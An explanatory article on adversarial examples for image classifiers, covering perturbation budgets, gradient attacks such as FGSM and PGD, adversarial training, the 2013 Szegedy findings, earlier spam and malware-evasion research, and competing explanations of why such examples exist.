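# Adversarial Examples: Their Discovery, Why They Remain Unsolved, and Whether They Are Real Features of the Data

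## What is an adversarial example, and how is one found?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately altered so that a trained machine-learning model misclassifies it, although its correct label has not changed. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term for photographs that looked untouched to a person but that a leading image classifier got wrong. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took a photograph of a panda that Google's GoogLeNet classifier had labelled correctly and shifted its pixel values by about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. GoogLeNet then labelled the picture a gibbon, with high confidence.

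Researchers have since found similar failures in speech recognition, text classification and malware detection, but they have studied images most closely. They have no general remedy and disagree about the cause. Some think the perturbations (the changes added to the input) exploit flaws in particular networks, while others think the perturbations contain patterns that really do predict the label.

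### Images, classifiers and gradients

To a computer, an image is a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, contains photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, each 32 pixels wide and 32 high. Every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so each image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Each is a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide it by 255 to get a value from 0 to 1. Listed in a fixed order, the numbers form a vector $x$, which is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and changing the image moves that point.

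A classifier is a function that assigns a label to each such point. A neural network does this by computing a score for every class and converting the scores into probabilities. Its prediction is the class with the highest probability. The scores depend on the network's weights $\theta$, the numbers that training adjusts. Training also uses a measure of error, the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, for an input $x$ with correct label $y$. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to $y$. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

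Standard training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which shows how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, and then adjusts the weights to lower it. Most attacks leave the weights alone and instead compute the gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$. For a CIFAR-10 image, this gradient has 3,072 entries, one for each pixel value. An entry is positive if slightly raising that value would increase the loss, and negative if slightly lowering it would. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training networks, computes all 3,072 entries in a single pass, so the attack needs no special equipment.

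### Measuring the size of a change

"Small" needs a number. Researchers measure a perturbation $\delta$ with a norm, and two norms dominate the literature. The L2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, whatever happens to the others:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2} \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

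The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest norm an attacker's perturbation may have. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark and leaderboard, sets ε at 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, and at 4/255 in L∞ for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

An 8/255 budget allows each of the 3,072 values to move up or down by as much as 8 of the 255 steps, about 3% of the full range, and all of them may move at once. A value of 120, for example, may become anything from 112 to 128, which gives 17 options. Since the values vary independently, there are roughly $10^{3780}$ possible images around a single photograph, far too many to check one by one.

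Spread evenly over the image, an L2 budget of 0.5 lets each value move by little more than 2 steps out of 255. An attacker can also use the whole budget on one value and move it halfway across the range, which the L∞ budget forbids. A perturbation that moves every value by the full 8 steps the L∞ budget allows has an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. A reader can therefore infer little about one norm from a figure for the other.

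### What the attacker wants and knows

A budget is part of what security researchers call a threat model, a statement of the attacker's capabilities, goals and knowledge. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to falsify, since an attacker with no limits can replace the picture.

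An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a wrong label the attacker chose in advance, such as "airplane" for a photograph of a dog. The difference matters most when there are many similar classes. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) observed that untargeted attacks on ImageNet can produce uninteresting errors, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another, so they also targeted the class the network had rated least likely.

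A white-box attacker has the complete model, including its weights, and can compute the input gradient directly. A black-box attacker lacks the model's internals. Some black-box attackers can query the model and read its probabilities, some get only the label, and some get no output at all. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing defences against white-box attackers, following the principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when its design is public.

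Keeping a model's weights secret also protects it less than one might expect, because an adversarial example made for one model tends to fool other, separately trained models. This is called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues reported it in 2013, including between networks trained on entirely different images. An attacker can therefore train a substitute model, compute perturbations with full knowledge of its weights, and try them on the target. In a small demonstration, Kurakin and colleagues printed altered pictures of a washing machine and pointed a phone at them. An image-recognition app misclassified the pictures, even though the researchers had not used the app to make them. Any explanation of why adversarial examples exist also has to account for transfer.

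### One step, then many

The simplest gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues. It takes one step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $y$ is its correct label and $\nabla_x L$ is the input gradient. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, +1 or −1. Adding ε times these signs to the image changes every pixel value by the full budget, in the direction that raises the loss.

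Under an L∞ budget, using only the signs of the gradient and ignoring its sizes is the best choice, provided that the loss is close to linear over the distance in question. The budget limits each input value separately, so changing one value doesn't reduce how far the others can move, and the loss increases most when every value moves as far as the budget allows. Goodfellow and colleagues designed the method around their argument that networks behave in a largely linear way. Random noise of the same size does far less damage because its pushes for and against the correct label tend to cancel.

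Real losses curve, and a direction that raises the loss at $x$ may stop doing so halfway to the edge of the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking short steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. Kurakin and colleagues used an early version, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard:

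$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

$x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, and α is the step size, which is smaller than ε. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ brings the image back within the budget whenever a step takes it outside. For L∞, this means clipping each pixel value. If a pixel began at 120, the budget is 8 levels and the attack has pushed the pixel to 129, the projection sets it back to 128. Values must also stay between 0 and 255 for the result to be an image. The method increases the loss, but it has "descent" in its name because this is the same as decreasing the loss's negative. A targeted attack replaces $y$ with the desired wrong label and subtracts the step, which lowers the loss for that label.

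Mądry and colleagues start PGD from a random point within the budget. On CIFAR-10, they trained with seven steps of 2/255 each inside a budget of 8/255, and tested with up to twenty steps. Because PGD could get stuck at a poor local maximum, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of images. The runs ended at many different points but with very similar loss values. This is good evidence, though not proof, that PGD gets close to the best a gradient method can do on those networks. They concede that there could be isolated, much higher maxima that following gradients would not reach.

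### Training against the attack

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training process. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as one formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The maximum is the attacker's problem of finding, for a given image and fixed weights, the perturbation within the budget ε that produces the highest loss. $\mathbb{E}$ averages that loss over images and labels from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The minimum is the defender's problem of finding weights that make this average as low as possible. Standard training is the special case in which ε is zero.

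In adversarial training, the computer takes a batch of training images, runs PGD on each against the current weights, updates the weights on the perturbed images with their original labels, and repeats. It has to compute new perturbations each time because the old ones were made for earlier weights. With seven PGD steps, every update requires seven more gradient computations than standard training.

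The quality of the inner search matters a lot. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained a network on a mixture of unaltered images and one-step adversarial examples. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, this cut the network's error rate on one-step adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained only on one-step examples with a large budget learn to handle those perturbations and have no resistance to PGD.

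### Robust accuracy

Ordinary accuracy is the share of test images that a model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under a specified attack and budget. Ideally, an image counts only if the model labels it correctly under every perturbation within the budget. The budget always allows zero perturbation, so robust accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy.

Researchers usually cannot compute a model's exact accuracy under the strongest allowed attack. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard (in practice, intractable at scale) even for very small networks. Researchers instead report the accuracy that remains after the attacks they tried, which is an upper bound because those attacks may have missed some adversarial examples. Some methods prove a lower bound, but it is often well below the true value.

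Mądry and colleagues' results for one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network show how much the choice of attack matters. All the attacks below had the same L∞ budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Model used to compute the perturbation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| One-step gradient sign | The network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The network itself | 45.8% |
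| PGD, 7 steps | A separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A copy with standard training | 86.0% |

This network appears almost immune when tested only with perturbations from an ordinary copy, but it fails on more than half the images under twenty steps of PGD on the network itself. The network is the same in both rows, so a robust accuracy is close to meaningless without a named attack and budget. The stated budget also matters when judging an attack. Carlini and colleagues say that if a defence claims to withstand L2 perturbations up to 1.5, a success outside that limit may be worth knowing about but does not refute the claim.

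Real attackers seldom care about norms, and Carlini and colleagues admit that these threat models are highly limited. They defend using them because a model that fails against tiny, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. However, resisting changes within the budget doesn't imply that a model will withstand those conditions.

### The assumption about labels

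An adversarial example must, by definition, keep its correct label, but the formulas don't include this condition. They only limit the norm of the change, on the assumption that the label will stay the same. That assumption is reasonable when the limit, ε, is very small and false when it is large. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban that reported 70% accuracy against one-step perturbations with ε = 0.7 on the 0-to-1 scale. An attacker who can change each value by more than 0.5 can turn every picture into the same grey square. A classifier must give all those squares the same answer, so in a ten-class task with balanced classes it can be right only about a tenth of the time. The reported 70% therefore reflected a weak attack, at a limit where no classifier could be robust.

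Failures also occur at budgets that researchers have used in practice. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered handwritten digits within an L∞ budget of 0.4, and people changed their answer for 88% of the examples made by hand. A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one that always places images with the same label closer together than images with different labels is as hard as solving the classification task itself. With such a measure, one could label every new image correctly by copying the label of its nearest known neighbour. Budgets such as 8/255 are therefore conventions, which researchers picked because changes of that size should not alter the label of an ordinary photograph.

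## What did Szegedy and colleagues find in 2013?

On 21 December 2013, Szegedy and colleagues at Google, Facebook, New York University and the University of Montreal posted online the paper that gave adversarial examples their name. They asked how little a picture has to change before a network gives it another label, rather than setting a perturbation budget and asking whether an attack succeeds within it. The answer was the second of two "intriguing properties" they reported, and the first concerned the inside of a network. In both cases they were testing something other researchers had taken for granted.

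### Single units and random directions

A network processes an image in layers, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers. Each number in the list is the activation of one unit. Researchers who wanted to know what a unit had learned looked for the images that activated it most. If those were all digits with a round lower stroke, they concluded that the unit detected round lower strokes.

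Szegedy and colleagues write $\phi(x)$ for the list of activations that a layer produces for image $x$. Reading off unit $i$ is the same as taking the inner product of $\phi(x)$ with a vector $e_i$ that has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. They repeated the exercise with a random vector $v$, which mixes all the units in the layer, and compared the images that came out on top:

$$x' = \arg\max_{x \in \mathcal{I}} \langle \phi(x), e_i \rangle \qquad \text{and} \qquad x' = \arg\max_{x \in \mathcal{I}} \langle \phi(x), v \rangle$$

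Here $\mathcal{I}$ is a set of images the network had not seen in training. They did this with a network for MNIST digits and with AlexNet, the winner of the 2012 ImageNet competition. The top images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as the top images for a single unit. For one random direction on MNIST, for example, the top images tended to be digits with a loop at the lower left. The researchers concluded that the meaning lies in the layer's activations taken together, and that individual units have no special status.

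The evidence for this is rows of pictures that the reader has to judge by eye. Slides from a Carnegie Mellon reading group, *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, question this evidence because people are very good at finding a theme that connects random items. Szegedy and colleagues' paper has no control to show how much meaning people see in a random handful of training images.

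### The nearest image with a different label

Researchers already hoped that deep networks would generalise to inputs far from their training images, such as the same object seen from another side. Szegedy and colleagues point out that this hope depends on a more modest assumption, that every image within a small enough radius of a training image $x$ should get a high probability for the correct class. The assumption seems safe for pictures because tiny changes don't normally turn one kind of object into another.

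To test it, they looked for the closest image to $x$ that the network would give some other chosen label $l$:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

Here $r$ is the perturbation, $f$ is the classifier, and $m$ is the number of pixel values. The first condition requires the classifier to assign the wrong label, and the second keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1.

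Solving this problem exactly is hard, because the label jumps from one class to another and gives an optimiser nothing to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the condition on the label with a penalty:

$$\text{minimise } c\,|r| + L(x+r,\, l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

Here $L$ is the loss for the wrong label $l$, as in other targeted attacks. The constant $c$ controls how heavily the formula penalizes changes to the image. If $c$ is very large, the best solution barely changes the image and the label stays correct, while a very small $c$ produces the label $l$ but changes the image more than necessary. The smallest successful change therefore comes from the largest $c$ that still produces $l$. The paper says to look for the smallest $c$ that works, which is probably a slip. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) restates the aim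 as finding the $c$ that yields an adversarial example at minimum distance from the original image.

Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, describe a version of the search in which the constant multiplies the loss instead, so they look for the smallest constant that works. They start with a tiny constant and keep doubling it, solving the problem each time, until the network gives the wrong label. They then test the midpoint between a constant that fails and one that succeeds, keep the half of the interval where failure changes to success, and repeat until the interval is negligible.

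For each value of the constant, an optimiser called box-constrained L-BFGS finds the best perturbation while keeping pixel values within set limits (the "box"). It uses recent gradients to estimate how the function curves, which lets it take better steps than plain gradient descent. Such methods need a lot of computation to adjust hundreds of millions of weights, but here they adjust only the pixels. Tabacof and Valle had 784 pixel values to adjust for an MNIST digit and 146,523 for a large photograph.

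The method would find the closest adversarial image if the loss were convex (shaped like a single bowl). A network's loss isn't convex, so a closer image may exist than the one the search returns, and the distances that Szegedy and colleagues report are upper limits on the smallest possible ones. The search is also slow, because each trial value of the constant needs its own optimisation. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018), this slowness made training on such examples almost impossible for large datasets.

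### Ostriches and digits

Szegedy and colleagues report that they found adversarial examples for every image they tried on every network they studied. For their best-known pictures, they took images that AlexNet classified correctly, chosen at random with no later selection, and changed each so that AlexNet labelled it an ostrich. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065. For MNIST, the paper defines distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel value, on a 0-to-1 scale. If the AlexNet figure uses the same measure, a typical pixel value changed by less than 2 on a 0-to-255 scale.

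They also fooled a car detector built on a network with about a billion weights, trained on some 10 million unlabelled YouTube images, but their detailed measurements all use MNIST. The table gives the average distortion needed to reduce each classifier's accuracy on its training images to zero. Weight decay is a penalty on large weights.

| MNIST classifier | Ordinary test error | Average distortion |
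|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight decay | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, medium weight decay | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear, strong weight decay | 20% | 0.14 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder features plus classifier | 1.9% | 0.086 |

The first three rows are linear classifiers with no hidden layers, so the problem was not confined to deep networks. Stronger weight decay made a linear classifier harder to fool, but the one that needed a distortion of 0.14 misclassified a fifth of ordinary digits. A distortion of 0.06 is about 15 steps out of 255, roughly nine times the AlexNet figure. Tabacof and Valle, who repeated the experiment with their own networks, also found that the changes to digits were larger and more visible than the changes to photographs.

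The size of a change explains little of its effect, since adversarial changes caused far more errors than much larger random noise. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors on the training images in either of the networks with two hidden layers, and at 0.3 it caused errors on only about 5%. Szegedy and colleagues also added noise with a standard deviation of 1, equal to the whole range from black to white. Accuracy was still 51%, although the digits were hardly readable, whereas an adversarial change about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

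### Transfer between networks

To test whether a perturbation was an accident of one training run, Szegedy and colleagues first showed each MNIST classifier the images they had altered to fool the others. All the classifiers had learned from the same training set. Images altered to fool the 200-unit network caused 20.3% error in the 100-unit network, while those altered to fool the 100-unit network caused only 6.6% error in the 200-unit network.

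Some of the larger error rates in this test overstate the effect of the adversarial images. The linear classifier with strong weight decay misclassified 21.1% of the adversarial images made for the 100-unit network, but it already misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered images.

In the more informative test, Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on different halves of the 60,000 MNIST training images. Networks A and B learned from the first half, and network C from the second. A and C had the same design, two hidden layers of 100 units each, while B had hidden layers of 123 and 456 units. They then altered the test images, which none of the networks had trained on, and measured each network's error.

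| Change to the test images | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Noise, 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Made for A, 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Made for B, 0.059 | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Made for C, 0.058 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Noise, 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| Made for A, amplified to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Made for B, amplified to 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
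| Made for C, amplified to 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |

Transfer was weak at the minimum distortion. Images that fooled A every time fooled C only 5.9% of the time, compared with 2.4% for noise of about the same size. This is partly because a search for the smallest change stops just across A's decision boundary (the surface where its label switches), so a network with a slightly different boundary will often still classify the image correctly. When Szegedy and colleagues increased the distortion to 0.1 in the same direction, C's error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of that size.

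The paper's account of the amplification contains mistakes. Its formula, taken literally, would shrink the perturbations, and the increase from 0.06 to 0.1 is given as 40% when it is about 67%. The distortions listed with the results are more plausible, given how sharply the errors rose.

Sharing training data helps transfer. The amplified images made for A fooled B, which had the same training data, 98% of the time and C only 43%, even though C has the same design as A. But C shared no training images with A and was still fooled that often, so overfitting to particular images cannot be the whole explanation. Szegedy and colleagues inferred that the networks' blind spots depend on the data distribution "in a non-obvious way". The experiment was small, with three simple networks and only handwritten digits, and it didn't identify what the networks share. One later proposal is that they learn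 the same predictive patterns from the data.

Szegedy and colleagues reasoned that if the errors were this general, training on adversarial examples might improve a network. They mixed a constantly refreshed pool of these examples into the training of a 100-unit MNIST network. Its test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for weight decay alone and about 1.3% with dropout, a method that switches off random units during training. The gain appeared only when they also perturbed the outputs of the hidden layers. These figures measure errors on ordinary digits, so they don't show whether the network became harder to attack.

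### How far each layer can stretch a change

For a very small change to alter the label, the network has to magnify it on the way through. Szegedy and colleagues tried to limit this magnification one layer at a time. A layer $\phi_k$ has a Lipschitz constant $L_k$ if it never increases the distance between two inputs by more than that factor:

$$\|\phi_k(x) - \phi_k(x+r)\| \le L_k \|r\|$$

The whole network can then magnify a change by at most the product of the constants, $L = L_1 \times L_2 \times \dots \times L_K$. Most layers in AlexNet multiply their input by a matrix of weights and set negative results to zero. Setting negative results to zero never moves two points further apart, so $L_k$ is at most the operator norm of the matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen any vector.

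They calculated upper bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for AlexNet's five convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three layers after them. Ignoring the normalisation layers, the product of these bounds is about 790,000.

A small bound $L$ would guarantee that small perturbations cannot change the predicted class. Suppose the correct class leads the next one by 10 points. A perturbation can reduce the gap between two scores by at most $\sqrt{2}\,L$ times its length, so any perturbation shorter than $10/(\sqrt{2}\,L)$ leaves the prediction unchanged. With AlexNet's bound, this length is about 0.000009. Changing a single pixel value by one step out of 255 is a perturbation of length about 0.004, so the guarantee covers no actual change to an image file.

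A large bound, however, doesn't prove that adversarial examples exist. The network reaches the product of the layers' bounds only if each layer passes on its change in exactly the direction that the next layer stretches most. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the bounds do not explain transfer. According to the reading-group notes, the account is also unpersuasive because a Lipschitz constant describes the worst case anywhere in the input space, while an adversarial example is a failure near one image. The calculation did suggest a remedy, penalising large bounds during training.

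### Pockets like the rational numbers

Szegedy and colleagues ended by asking how a network that generalises well can be confused by images that look just like ordinary ones. They guessed that adversarial images are so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet "dense (much like the rational numbers)", so that virtually every test image has one near it. They admitted that they did not have a deep understanding of how often such images occur.

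Between any two real numbers, however close, there is a rational number (a fraction of whole numbers), but the probability that a real number picked at random from an interval is rational is zero. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, use this to construct a classifier that sorts numbers into positive and negative, correctly for every irrational number and incorrectly for every rational one. The probability of an error on a randomly chosen number is zero, yet there are misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to every number.

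The example proves that a classifier can have excellent test accuracy and still make errors next to every input. Tanay and Griffin object that it doesn't explain why training would produce such a strange rule. They read the original paper as attributing the pockets to the strong non-linearity of deep networks. But the MNIST table includes linear classifiers, whose boundaries are flat and have no pockets. Goodfellow and colleagues rejected the non-linearity guess a year after the original paper and argued that networks are too linear.

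Tabacof and Valle tested whether adversarial images are scattered like the rational numbers. If they were, a small random change to one would almost always restore the correct label. Tabacof and Valle made 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers, added random noise to each image 100 times, and checked the label. Moving the images completely out of the adversarial region took noise considerably stronger than the perturbation that had put them there. The adversarial regions were therefore far too thick for the comparison to hold, though the regions around the original images were more stable still.

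### Earlier attacks on spam filters and malware detectors

In 2024, the International Conference on Learning Representations named the paper runner-up for its first Test of Time award, which covered papers from 2013 and 2014. ICLR (2024) credited it with helping to start research on adversarial attacks and defences. The 2018 survey goes further and calls Szegedy and colleagues the first to discover the phenomenon. Biggio and Roli (2017) disagree in *Wild Patterns*. They date the field to 2004 and describe the 2013 work as a parallel discovery, but they also wrote the competing paper and so have a stake in the answer.

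The early work was about spam. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated filtering as a game in which every change to a message has a cost for the spammer. Their "minimum cost camouflage" is the nearest message, measured by cost, that the filter accepts as legitimate. The 2013 definition is the same idea with a different measure of distance. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, tested filters trained on half a million Hotmail messages. By adding 150 or fewer words typical of legitimate mail, a spammer could get half of the blocked spam past either of two common filters. If the spammer could send test messages first, 30 words were enough. A reader would see the extra words, but the message would still be spam.

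These filters add up a weight for each word, so the attacker can see which words count most. By 2013 some researchers believed that non-linear classifiers would be much harder to evade. Biggio, Corona and colleagues showed how to attack those too in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013). Their method was essentially PGD applied to the classifier's score, four years before the paper by Mądry and colleagues.

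Their main target was software that detects malicious PDF files by counting keywords. An attacker can easily add keywords to a PDF but can't safely remove them, so the attack only added them. Adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear classifier. The success rate was only slightly lower when the attacker had just 100 sample files and a substitute classifier trained on them. Biggio and Roli call this the first experiment to show transfer, at least between classifiers of the same type trained on different data.

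Biggio and colleagues also altered an MNIST "3" so that a linear classifier labelled it "7". The changes were easy to see, as they weren't trying to hide or minimize them. They argued that an attacker should aim for a confident error, because an attack that barely crosses the boundary fails as soon as someone adjusts the threshold. The minimum distortions that Szegedy and colleagues found transferred weakly between networks, which fits that argument.

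Earlier researchers had already shown that small, calculated changes can defeat a classifier, and had used gradients to find them. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues were instead trying to see what deep networks had learned, and expected that changing a label would require visible changes to the object or its background. But they found that leading image networks failed on every photograph they tried, after changes that people could hardly see, and that some of the errors carried over to networks with other designs and other training data.

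In tests by Biggio and colleagues, by contrast, neural networks had seemed much more robust than the other classifiers. They attributed this to the network's score being almost flat far from the decision boundary, which left the attack almost no gradient to follow. When they added a term that pulled the altered files towards known legitimate ones, the attack worked on the networks as well.

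## What explanations were offered before the features account?

Szegedy and colleagues found that tiny calculated changes fool networks that withstand much larger random noise, and that the same changes often fool other networks. Before the features account appeared in 2019, researchers had attributed these findings to the linearity of networks, the angle of their decision boundaries, the geometry of high-dimensional space and a shortage of training data. The features account says that the perturbations contain patterns that really predict the label. Two more explanations, from 2021, like the older ones, don't rely on such patterns, so they belong with them.

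### Many small pushes in the same direction

Goodfellow and colleagues began with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. If the weights are $w$, a perturbation $\eta$ changes the score by $w \cdot \eta$. For this classifier, the fast gradient sign method moves every input value by the full budget $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight. With $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the score then moves by $\varepsilon m n$.

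Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier gives each of its 3,072 inputs a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, and the budget is 8/255. One pixel value can change the score by only about 0.0003. If all of them move with the signs of their weights, the effects add up:

$$3072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.96$$

If the signs are random, about half of the changes raise the score and half lower it, and what remains is typically

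$$\sqrt{3072} \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.017$$

The calculated change is therefore about 55 (√3072) times as effective as random noise of the same size. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the ratio is about 388.

Deep networks aren't linear, but their parts nearly are, since most units do no more than set negative results to zero. Designers choose such units because they make training easier. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this leaves networks too linear to resist an attack designed for a linear model. Their evidence was that the attack works in a single step. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it produced these results:

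| MNIST classifier | Error under attack | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax (linear, no hidden layers) | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout (deep, piecewise linear) | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| RBF (responds only near learned points) | 55.4% | 1.2% |

Under attack, the error rate of a linear classifier that only distinguished 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. The RBF network, the one strongly non-linear model in the table, also made many errors but assigned them almost no confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to build deep networks with the same property but could not train them to fit even the training set well. A budget of 0.25 is also large, since it lets every pixel value move by 64 of the 255 steps. A person can easily see this change, although the digits remain readable.

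Tanay and Griffin found the argument unconvincing because the effect of the perturbation grows with the number of inputs, but so does the score it has to overcome. They enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size, both with 2.7% error. The perturbation needed an L2 length of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one to make the classifier get 99% of the test digits wrong. Both lengths work out to about 0.16 per pixel, so the larger images were no easier to attack, despite having about fifty times as many pixels.

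They also built a linear problem without any adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the noise and gives every pixel on the right about the same weight, so small changes add up as Goodfellow and colleagues describe. But an attacker has to turn the right half mid-grey to reach the boundary, and then a person couldn't tell the image's class either.

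The accumulated change alters the label only if it exceeds the image's distance from the boundary. In the worked example, a shift of 0.96 is enough only if the score was within 0.96 of the threshold. Linearity explains why calculated changes move the score so much more than random noise does, but not why training leaves ordinary photographs so close to a boundary.

### A boundary tilted towards the data

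Tanay and Griffin themselves argue that the boundary tilts towards the data in directions where the data hardly vary. For example, two classes of points on a sheet of paper might lie around −1 and +1 on the horizontal axis, with almost no vertical spread. A vertical boundary through zero separates them, and a point at +1 has to move a distance of 1 to cross it. If the boundary is rotated about zero until it almost lies along the horizontal axis, it still separates the classes, because the points are so close to the axis, but a short vertical move now takes a point across.

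The tilt barely lowers accuracy on a test set. Tanay and Griffin work out a case with a horizontal variance of 1 and a vertical variance of one millionth. Turning the boundary from 9° to 81° away from upright changes the label of only 0.2% of the points, but it brings the boundary more than six times closer to a typical point. Random noise would also seldom reveal the tilt, because in thousands of dimensions noise rarely points in the one direction in which the boundary is close.

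A classifier's decision boundary might tilt to fit a few awkward training examples. Tanay and Griffin tested this with linear support vector machines, varying the regularisation, a penalty for fitting the training data too closely. With a strong penalty, the classifier behaved like one that assigns each image to the class with the nearer average, and fooling it took larger perturbations. With too weak a penalty, it overfitted by tilting along directions in which the data varied little, and very small perturbations fooled it.

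These results concern flat boundaries, and their extension to deep networks rests mostly on intuition. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) offers some indirect support. It reports that adversarial training with stronger attacks brings adversarial examples closer to the image manifold, the thin, curved region of pixel space that ordinary images occupy, and conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the boundary's tilt.

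### Errors that lie close to everything

Another line of work attributes adversarial examples to the geometry of high-dimensional space. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied an artificial task in which a classifier must identify which of two concentric spheres a point lies on. The spheres are in 500 dimensions and have radii of 1 and 1.3. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then ran PGD but kept each point on its own sphere, so that its correct label could not change. The attack still found errors, at an average distance of only 0.18 from a random starting point on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

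Suppose a classifier gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong. The errors are as far as possible from a typical point when they form a cap around a pole. A cap covering 1% of the surface starts at a latitude of about 78° on an ordinary globe, far from most places, but at about 6° in 500 dimensions.

This happens because the squares of a point's coordinates must add up to 1. With $n$ coordinates, each is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.045 when $n$ is 500. Almost the whole surface therefore lies close to the equator, whichever pole one chooses, and a cap has to come down almost to the equator to contain 1% of it. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. Gilmer and colleagues used it to prove an upper limit on the average distance $d(E)$ from a random point to the nearest error, which is approximately

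$$d(E) \lesssim \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the error rate, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The limit is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and about 0.21 for one error in a million, so making ten thousand times fewer errors only about doubles the distance. The limit holds for any classifier. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three different designs, and these came close to it.

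The limit does not apply to a perfect classifier, and one is possible here. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid. With 50 million training points, it learned a boundary with no errors. With one million, it still made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of the ellipsoid's 500 axes had the wrong length, and adversarial examples existed. When they started training from a perfect solution, adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps, because training improves the average loss, not the worst case. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that another method can classify the spheres almost perfectly, even under attack, from a modest amount of data.

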